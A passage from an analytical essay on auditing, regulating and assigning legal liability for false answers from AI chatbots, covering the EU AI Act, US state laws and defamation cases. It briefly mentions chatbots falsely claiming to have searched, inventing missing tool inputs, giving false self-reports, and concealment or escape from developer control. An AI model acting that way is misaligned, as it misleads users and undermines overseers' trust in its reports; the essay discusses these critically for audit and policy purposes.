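In another of their examples, someone who wants to discourage vaccination has a model summarise true news stories accurately, then adds misleading context separately. Every statement from the model would pass a test of truthfulness, so only examining the finished message could reveal the deception.

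### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, reject the choice between models and products. They propose three connected audits.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what | Staff, premises, documents and training data |
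| Model | Performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, before anyone adapts the model to a product | The model itself, including the ability to change its settings and weights, and the training data |
| Application | Whether the product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the product affects people before and after release | Often only inputs and outputs |

Each audit supplies evidence for the others. The model audit lists weaknesses, the application audit checks whether the product accounts for them, and records of the product in use go back to the developer. Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications alone would not be enough, because developers control some foreseeable risks that companies building on their models can't fix. They want governance and model audits to be obligatory for developers and application audits to be more selective.

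The scheme suits truthfulness well, but its priorities would need to change. Mökander and colleagues say that a model audit should cover traits with predictable effects on products. They count truthfulness among these traits and suggest measuring it with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas. But they warn that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. If predictable effects are the standard, a general truthfulness score is a weak basis for approving a medical or legal product.

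Search has made the application audit more important since 2023, because much of the content of a product's answers now comes from retrieved pages rather than the model's weights. Auditors who see only inputs and outputs can rarely tell what caused an error, as the outside tests of finished products showed. The three audits also have no obvious place for the company that supplies the search index, which may be neither the model's developer nor the product's owner.

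*Frontier AI Auditing* favours auditing the developer as a whole and concentrates on serious harm. A developer could therefore do well in such an audit even if its model often gave ordinary false answers. The paper's review of 300 recorded AI incidents found that its risk categories left out some minor cases, such as a machine-learning book with invented citations.

### Starting from the claim

The arguments above fit different claims, so an auditor should settle the claim before choosing what to test. The procedure has four steps:

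1. State the claim with a kind of question, a kind of user and, where possible, a number. Nobody can test "the assistant is truthful".
2. List everything that could make the claim false if it changed, and test the smallest part of the system that contains all of it.
3. Obtain the access that this test needs, or narrow the claim.
4. Name the changes that would require a new test.

Suppose a company sells an assistant to hospital pharmacists. It rents the model from another company and adds its own system prompt, a search index of drug leaflets and a dose calculator.

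| Claim | What to test | Access | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the common drug interactions when search is down | Bare model, closed-book | A dated version without the company's prompt | New weights |
| The model doesn't contradict its own beliefs to promote a product | Configured model, with neutral questions and questions under pressure | The same version and the company's prompt; the weights for a deeper check | New weights or prompt |
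| The index holds the current leaflet for every drug the hospital uses | Search index alone | A list of its contents with dates | A new leaflet or drug |
| Each dose matches the leaflet it cites | Configured model with fixed leaflets | The passages that the model receives | New weights or prompt, or a new way of selecting passages |
| The assistant asks for a missing body weight before it calculates a dose | Deployed system, over several turns | A user account and records of tool calls | New weights, prompt, calculator or interface |
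| The assistant admits when a search has failed | Deployed system with search switched off | Control of the search tool | New weights, prompt, search tool or interface |
| Fewer than 2% of answers contain an error that could harm a patient | Deployed system | A random sample of real questions and answers, graded by specialists | Any change above, or a new group of users |
| The company learns of changes to the model before pharmacists do | Governance | Contracts, change records and staff | A new supplier, an incident or the passing of a year |

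The audit should separately test what the system does when the patient's body weight is missing. When *Phare* removed a piece of information that a tool needed, models tended to invent it and call the tool anyway. The calculator would then work correctly but give a dose based on an invented weight.

To test the 2% claim, the auditor can draw 149 answers at random. If none contains a dangerous error, the claim passes at 95% confidence, because a system with a 2% error rate would produce a sample with no dangerous errors less than 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.049). A plan that allows one error would need about 236 answers. The auditor has to fix the plan in advance, since anyone who keeps drawing new samples will eventually get one that passes.

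If a fault affects one answer in a thousand, a sample of 149 answers has about an 86% chance of missing it. An audit of the underlying model helps with such faults because the auditor can run many thousands of questions or examine the weights for signs of concealment. The argument that a downstream audit needs an upstream one is therefore persuasive for rare or hidden faults, but too strong for common errors, which the pharmacists' own questions can reveal.

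*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certificate list the conditions it rests on and stop being valid when one of them changes materially. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, review new models when they come out, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. For this assistant, someone has to decide what counts as a material change to the index. If every revised leaflet suspended the certificate, the certificate would hardly ever be valid. The auditor could instead recheck the index automatically, have the company run 200 control questions every night, and agree in advance how many failures suspend the certificate.

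Every finding in the table should expire when the model's weights change, except those about the index and governance. That includes findings about how well the system prompt works, since a rule that helped one model a great deal may do little for its successor. If the model's supplier offers neither dated versions nor notice of changes, the auditor can report only how the assistant performed on the days of the test.

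The company might also give the auditor a more careful version than the one the hospital uses. To check for this, the auditor can send some of the same questions from an ordinary pharmacist's account and compare the answers.

The published result should include what Vishwarupe and colleagues call a scope-of-claim statement, which specifies the configurations that the evidence covers. For the pharmacists' assistant, it might state that specialists found no dangerous error in 149 randomly chosen answers from the first two weeks of October 2026, and name the model version, system prompt and index used. It should also state that the finding doesn't cover questions in other languages or use by patients at home.

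## How regulation divides duties between models and systems

Unlike an auditor, who can choose what to examine, a regulator has to apply the categories in the law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. It requires accuracy only from systems in certain sensitive uses, and it mainly requires documentation from model developers. The US states of Illinois, California and New York have laws on leading AI developers, but they concern catastrophes.

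### Who counts as what

Article 3 of the EU AI Act uses essentially the broad definition of an AI system given earlier. It also defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. Under these definitions, Claude's weights are a model and the claude.ai product is a system. The Act has no separate category for a configured model, but one that a company offered to customers would probably count as a system.

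| Role | Who has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name | Anthropic, for Claude's weights |
| Provider of a system | The same, for a system | Anthropic, for claude.ai |
| Downstream provider | A system provider that builds a model into its product | A shop that offers an assistant running on Claude under the shop's own name |
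| Deployer | An organisation or professional that uses a system under its own authority | A law firm that uses a legal research tool |

One company can have several of these roles. A person who asks a chatbot a question at home has none of them.

A company that retrains someone else's model may also become a model provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifier becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ further operations, which few companies could afford. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes. The Commission's interpretation doesn't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

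The computing power used to change a model is a poor measure of how much the change affects honesty. The shop assistant described earlier misleads customers because of one instruction never to mention product recalls. Adding that instruction requires no training, so the shop doesn't become a provider of the model. The shop is still the provider of a system, but that role carries no duty to make a shopping assistant accurate.

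### What the developer has to pass on

Article 53 requires a model's provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first, which regulators can request, covers how the provider trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results. The second is for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties.

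The Commission's list for the second set includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information about the training and test data, but not evaluation results. A company could therefore receive everything on the list without learning how often the model gives wrong answers when search is off. Arguably, nobody has a good understanding of a model's limitations without that figure. This seems the better reading of the article, but a developer might resist it because the article also protects the provider's trade secrets.

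Developers that release a model and its weights under a free and open licence don't have to prepare either set of documents. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

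Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement seems to cover a company that supplies a search index.

The same article applies when someone turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 require the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give the new provider access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, which a chatbot company could probably do with a sentence in its terms of use.

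### Where the Act requires accuracy

The main accuracy rule is in Article 15, which covers only high-risk systems. Their providers must design them to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act does not specify a number for the appropriate level. According to Recital 74, an explanatory note that precedes the articles, it depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

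High-risk systems fall into two groups: systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The accuracy duty isn't yet in force for either group because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause, since other parts of the Act still apply.

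Once the duty starts, the stated accuracy may be hard to interpret. Article 15 doesn't prescribe a measure, although it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A provider could state that 95% of its system's claims are correct without disclosing the share of responses that contain no incorrect claims, which could be much lower. The provider could also measure accuracy on a fixed set of documents but sell a product that searches the live web.

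Consistency is also difficult for a system with search, because its index changes every day. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider can therefore plan for routine index updates from the start. If it later switches search companies and accuracy falls, that may well be a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that companies have to work out in advance which changes will trigger new duties. It notes that using a system for a new purpose can also move it into a higher risk category.

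### Testing models with tools under the Code of Practice

Model providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

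The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that it applies to providers of such models and "not AI systems", but it doesn't limit them to testing bare models. According to a summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's third appendix requires companies to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, guard against the model deceiving the testers, and match the conditions in which people are likely to use or misuse it. Examples include giving the model tools, surrounding software, better prompts and more computing time.

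The Code can therefore require a developer to test its model with search attached, but for a different reason from the truthfulness tests described earlier. The developer is trying to find the most dangerous thing the model can do with help, so if the model successfully designs a weapon in one attempt out of five, the one success is what matters. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the typical error rate, which testing for the best performance doesn't give. A company could follow this part of the Code closely without ever measuring how often its chatbot misreports a web page.

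The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### One chatbot under the Act

Suppose a small Dutch company offers a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing law. It rents a model from an American developer, adds a system prompt and a third company's web search, and sells the result under its own name. Tenants' associations use it in their offices, and tenants use it at home.

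The American developer is the model's provider, so it must supply the documents on capabilities and limitations. The Dutch company is a downstream provider, and the associations are deployers. The search company has no comparable duties, because the Act requires a written agreement with suppliers only for high-risk systems, and general advice to tenants isn't a high-risk use.

The chatbot does fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. The Dutch company has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and has to mark the chatbot's output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Neither duty concerns whether the chatbot's answers are true. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that these duties began on 2 August 2026, that older systems have until 2 December to add the marks, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

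The chatbot might give a tenant the wrong notice period from memory, repeat a repealed rule from an outdated page, or link to a real court decision that doesn't support its answer. It might also claim to have checked three government websites when it ran no search. None of these answers breaches a duty of accuracy under the Act, and the false claim about searching doesn't breach Article 50 as long as the tenant knows that an AI system wrote it.

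The same software could come under the accuracy duty if someone used it differently.

| Product | False answer | Accuracy duty |
|---|---|---|
| The tenants' chatbot | The wrong notice period | None |
| The same software, adapted to assess job applicants | An invented gap in a candidate's work history | Article 15, from 2 December 2027 |
| The pharmacists' assistant, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | The wrong dose | Article 15, from 2 August 2028 |
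| The model, before anyone builds it into a product | A drug interaction that doesn't exist | None, though the developer must document the model's limitations |

Two other parts of the Act can apply to false answers in extreme cases. Article 5 bans purposefully deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It could apply if the Dutch company built the chatbot to trick tenants into giving up their deposits, but not if the false answer was a mistake. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, but this duty applies only after the harm has occurred.

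Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act leaves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety untouched, so those rules may still apply. This does not settle whether a tenant can claim compensation.

The Act's silence on ordinary chatbots is understandable, because its test of accuracy depends on the intended purpose and a general chatbot has no single purpose. A regulator would struggle to set one acceptable error rate for birth dates, legal advice and recipes. The silence is harder to justify for the tenants' chatbot, which has a clear purpose and which its company could easily test on a few hundred questions about housing law. The Act could have required such companies to publish an error rate without setting a maximum. This would have cost them much less than a full high-risk assessment,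 and users could have compared products.

### The American state laws

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first US state law to require independent audits of AI models. The law firm finds it otherwise very similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also require large developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to disclose how they handle safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that companies in Illinois must report significant safety incidents, and that employees who raise concerns get confidential channels and legal protection.

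Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company that must be audited.

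The audit is narrow in scope. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that developers must publish plans for managing "catastrophic risks" and that auditors check whether they follow those plans. These risks are incidents in which a model contributes to mass casualties or major property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out attacks on its own or escaping its developer's control. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also describes the disclosure duties as concerning catastrophic risks. An auditor would therefore have no reason under this law to check how often a chatbot invents court cases.

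The audit could still cover honesty indirectly. A model that conceals what it has done is harder to control, so a developer might promise in its plan to test for deception. The auditor would then check that the developer ran the tests. But the developer chooses what to promise, so a company with a vague plan may pass more easily than one with a demanding plan.

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models. The rule applies to the company, not to its model. A developer could break it by publishing a system card that hides a dangerous test result, but not through a chatbot's wrong answer about a tenancy.

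California legislators introduced two other bills in 2025. SB 813 proposed independent bodies to certify AI models and applications, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither bill had created a duty to commission audits by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins found nothing in California or New York law comparable to the Illinois requirement. A register could make audits of truthfulness more trustworthy, but it wouldn't require anyone to commission them.

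### Regulating the company

The EU's duties depend on how powerful a model is or how people use a system. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as high spending on AI research and development. The Illinois audit rule combines model and company criteria, since it applies only to companies that develop frontier models and exceed the revenue threshold.

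Regulating the company suits failures that no single component explains. Claude's omission of the fake search results, for example, resulted from both its training against planted instructions and an interface that hid the raw results. A rule about only the weights or only the interface might have missed the problem, but Anthropic could change both. A company also keeps its testing staff and incident records when it replaces a model, so a regulator wouldn't have to start again with each release.

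Spending and revenue are only rough signs of danger. A new company could train a very capable model before it earns $500 million, and the Illinois audit rule wouldn't cover it. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by combining several thresholds, as the EU does when it lets the Commission designate models that fall below the compute limit. A large company may also have sound procedures but sell one badly designed product. An examination of the procedures could miss that, so someone also has to test the products.

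For truthfulness, the most serious objection to a rule for large developers is that many false answers come from companies that don't develop models. Such a rule could make the American company improve the model behind the tenants' chatbot. But it wouldn't apply to the Dutch company, which wrote the prompt, chose the search tool and could keep sending tenants to pages about repealed laws.

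## Who is liable for a false answer

A person or company harmed by a false answer can go to court even where no regulation requires the answer to be true. Suppose the Dutch tenants' chatbot falsely tells its users that a letting agency was convicted of stealing deposits, and the agency loses clients. The agency could try to recover its losses from the American company that developed the model, the company that supplies the search results, the Dutch company that runs the chatbot, or the publisher of a page that the chatbot used.

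The same false answer could arise in four ways.

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Invented | No page mentions a conviction, and the model made it up |
| Copied | A blog falsely reports a conviction, and the chatbot repeats it |
| Misread | A newspaper correctly reports the conviction of another agency with a similar name, and the chatbot confuses the two |
| Outdated | An appeal court overturned the agency's conviction and the newspaper corrected its page, but the search index still holds the old version |

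The agency's obvious claim is for defamation, a false statement made to others that damages a person's or company's reputation. Whether the claim succeeds depends largely on whether a court treats the answer as the chatbot company's own statement or as somebody else's.

### Whose statement is it?

The most detailed ruling on this question comes from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich. On 28 May 2026, it issued an interim injunction against Google over two AI Overviews about a publishing house. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of the publisher's online shop. The overviews for that search began with "Yes" and linked the shop to subscription traps and unrelated companies.

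The overviews combined several of the four versions. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. The first source, a law firm's warning about those companies, didn't mention the publisher. Other accusations, such as ignoring customers' letters, may have come from anonymous reviews.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after learning of an obvious violation. German courts give ordinary search engines this protection because they can't check every page and the internet would be unusable without them. The Munich court refused to extend it to AI Overviews because Google's AI had evaluated the results in its own words and added claims that no page contained. Google could also have compared the overviews with their sources without contacting anyone. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher might have nobody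 to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the statements.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google had reworded the reviews as facts and couldn't show that they were true. Copying from an unreliable page is therefore not a safe defence in Germany.

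The injunction orders Google to stop making the claims but awards no damages. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Google would owe compensation. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the ruling isn't final and that Google said it would appeal.

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. AI Overviews had named branded perfumes and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that Google hadn't used the brands in its own advertising, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and every statement had a link. The firm considers the two rulings compatible. In its view, an answer looks more like the provider's own statement the further it departs from its sources. That would make groundedness legally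 important, but trademark and defamation law apply different tests, so the Berlin ruling gives a provider little protection when its chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a source.

The 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* resembles the misread version. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the page it linked to said he couldn't. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, without requiring him to show how the chatbot worked. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt was the user who relied on the answer, not the subject of it.

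### The American defamation cases

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and received a summary that falsely described the complaint as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) attributes the result to ChatGPT's warnings about inaccuracy and to Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the output. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) adds that the court considered what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have concluded.

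These facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, because the case concerned a single reader who didn't believe the claim. The letting agency would have a stronger case because it lost clients.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, makes a claim much like the agency's. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, but no such lawsuit existed. The company and four of its officers sued in March 2025. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) puts the alleged losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the complaint states that none of the pages Google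 cited contained the accusation, and the case had moved from state to federal court. These accounts describe the company's allegations, and none reports a ruling on whether Google is liable.

Claims Journal (2026) reports that the activist Robby Starbuck dropped a lawsuit against Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He is also suing Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and a criminal conviction. He says Google's AI invented the statements and their sources. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026.

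As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove "actual malice", meaning those responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Adams also noted that Delaware, unlike the Georgia court, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

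At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations and decide only whether he could possibly succeed, so the ruling gives little indication of who will win. Google argued that its warnings to users defeat the claim, but Adams did not decide that yet because there was no evidence so far of which users had seen which warning.

Starbuck alleges that the chatbot admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and being deliberately biased against him. Adams allowed both allegations because they were possible. The chatbot's admissions are very weak evidence, since models often give false accounts of their own work, and a model can't count the people who received an answer unless it can read usage records. Google's logs would be much better evidence.

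### Section 230 and composed answers

American companies may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from holding an online service liable as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. If someone posts a lie about the agency on Facebook, the agency can sue that person but not Meta. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

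An answer composed from search results falls between these cases, because the facts may come from other people's pages but the model selects them and writes the sentences. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't protect AI companies from claims over their chatbots' statements. A legal expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company, hadn't raised Section 230 in a case against it.

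The best argument for protection is that a chatbot only remixes existing information. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail when the claimant can prove that the false information didn't exist before the chatbot published it. That seems right, and it defeats the defense when the chatbot invented the answer or misread a source. Copied answers are still open to dispute. A chatbot that quotes the blog and names it is acting much like a search engine, but one that states the conviction as a fact has added its own assertion, even if every detail came from the blog.

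The 2026 rulings don't settle whether Section 230 protects an answer composed from search results. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two cases against Meta from March. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted it because the claimants objected to how Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. The court later dismissed *Bouck* on other grounds, and neither case involved an answer composed from search results. The ruling on Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's case doesn't settle the question either, because Google didn't use Section 230 in that motion.

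Applied to the letting agency, these arguments suggest the following results.

| Version | Chatbot company, on the Munich court's reasoning | Chatbot company, under Section 230 | Publisher of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Liable | Probably unprotected | There is no such page |
| Copied | Probably liable if it restates the claim as fact | Best case for protection | Can be sued |
| Misread | Liable | Probably unprotected | Not liable, because its report is true |
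| Outdated | Probably liable, at least after a warning | Possibly protected | Probably not liable, because it corrected its report |

The outdated version is the most troubling under American law because, if Section 230 applies, the agency may have nobody to sue even though the false answer harmed it.

The table leaves out the model's developer and the search supplier because these rulings give little guidance on them. OpenAI and Google ran products built on their own models, and Google also ran the search engine, so the Munich court could rely on Google's control over the whole system. In the Dutch example, the chatbot company controls the instructions, but only the developer can change the weights. The search supplier would have a good argument for the same protection as an ordinary search engine, because it only passes on pages.

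### When a false answer injures someone

Under product liability law, the claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The letting agency couldn't claim under the EU's version, which compensates only individuals and excludes purely financial losses. A patient injured by a wrong dose from the pharmacists' assistant might be able to claim.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) revises these rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect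 or that the law requires.

However, the Directive also states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An assistant that only displays a wrong dose from a web page looks rather like that newspaper, while one that invents a dose or misreads a correct leaflet looks more like faulty software. The patient's claim is therefore probably weakest when the assistant copied the wrong dose, though courts haven't yet applied the new Directive to a chatbot's answer.

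If the assistant is defective, the patient can claim compensation from the company that makes it. The model's developer is also liable if the assistant's maker built in the model as a component and a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The search index could count as a component too, because the Directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves. But *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that a small software supplier's contract may protect it from a claim by the final manufacturer to recover compensation paid to the patient.

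A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence isn't available if the cause was a software update, a missing safety update or a connected service under the manufacturer's control. So in the outdated version, if the assistant's maker was able to keep the leaflets current, it couldn't defend itself by showing that they were current at launch. Another company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable, except for damage caused by a part the modification didn't affect.

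The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work. It doesn't cover lost income on its own, damage to reputation, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A tenant who pays two months' extra rent because the chatbot gave the wrong notice period can't recover the money under the Directive, though contract or consumer law may help.

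The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims outside product liability, including the agency's, therefore depend mainly on each country's law.

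### What a claimant has to show

Much of the evidence is in the hands of the companies that the claimant wants to sue.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated copy of the question and the full answer | What the chatbot stated | The user |
| Cancelled contracts or medical records | The harm | The claimant |
| Warnings sent to the company | What it knew, and when | Both sides |
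| The number of people who received the answer | How far the claim spread | The company that runs the product |
| The disclaimers that users saw | Whether a reader could reasonably have believed the answer | The company that runs the product |
| The system prompt, search queries and retrieved text | Which part of the system failed | The company that runs the product, and sometimes the search supplier |
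| The model's version and test results | Whether the developer knew of the fault | The developer |

A claimant can sometimes prove much of its case without the logs. The Munich publisher proved what the overviews contained with copies attached to emails and a printout of a results page. Anyone could open the links and see that the linked pages didn't support the accusations. Google also had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, and it failed. The publisher lost on two statements. The first, that it worked with a debt collector, wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publisher offered no evidence that it was false. The second, that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, didn't appear in either overview.

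Google had replaced the disputed text by the time of the ruling, but the court still found a risk that the AI would produce it again. Anyone who wants to dispute an answer should save it at once, because it may later disappear.

Logs matter most in the version where the page was outdated. The newspaper's page is now correct, so without a log of the retrieved text, nobody can tell whether the chatbot used an old copy or misread the new one. Telling an invented answer from a misread one can also require the retrieved text, but the agency doesn't need to know which it was if the chatbot company is liable for both.

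The revised Directive helps injured people with this problem. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. American claimants can usually demand such evidence only after their case survives a motion to dismiss, so the *Starbuck* ruling is valuable to the plaintiff even though it decides little. In both systems, a court cannot order a company to disclose logs it never kept.

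### Should the developer share the cost?

The simplest rule would make the company that runs the product liable for its false answers. People in this debate often call that company the deployer, a word the AI Act uses differently. The Dutch company chose the model, wrote the instructions and decided whether anyone would check the answers. It also knows that its users are tenants, which the developer may not know. The claimant would have one obvious defendant and wouldn't need to trace the error to its source. The company could demand compensation from its suppliers by contract.

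This rule is weaker when the fault is in the model's weights. Suppose an error in a model causes €1,000 of harm a year in each of 500 products, and the developer could remove it for €100,000. Fixing it would prevent €500,000 of harm a year, but no single product company could justify the cost, and none can change the weights. If only those companies pay for the harm, the developer may have little reason to fix the error. Contracts could pass the cost back to the developer, but a small company is unlikely to get a large developer to agree. The small company may also go bankrupt before it has compensated a seriously injured patient.

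Shared liability solves some of these problems but can be unfair to the developer. The shop assistant conceals product recalls because the shop instructed it to, and the developer may never have seen that instruction. A developer held liable for false answers caused by its clients' instructions and search indexes might refuse to serve small companies or charge them much more. Shared liability also encourages defendants to blame each other, and automated diagnosis of the fault is too unreliable to settle these disputes.

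It is better to let the claimant recover full damages from the company that runs the product, and let that company recover from the developer if it can show that the fault lay in the model's weights. People with physical injuries should also be able to claim directly from the developer, as the Directive allows when a defective model caused the harm. For defamation, a direct claim makes most sense when the developer has been warned that its model produces a particular false accusation and has done nothing, because the same falsehood could reappear in every product built on the model.

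The companies would still have to divide the cost of errors that happen only when two faults combine, such as an outdated page and a model that ignores the date on it. They would do better to agree in their contract how much each will pay before anything goes wrong.
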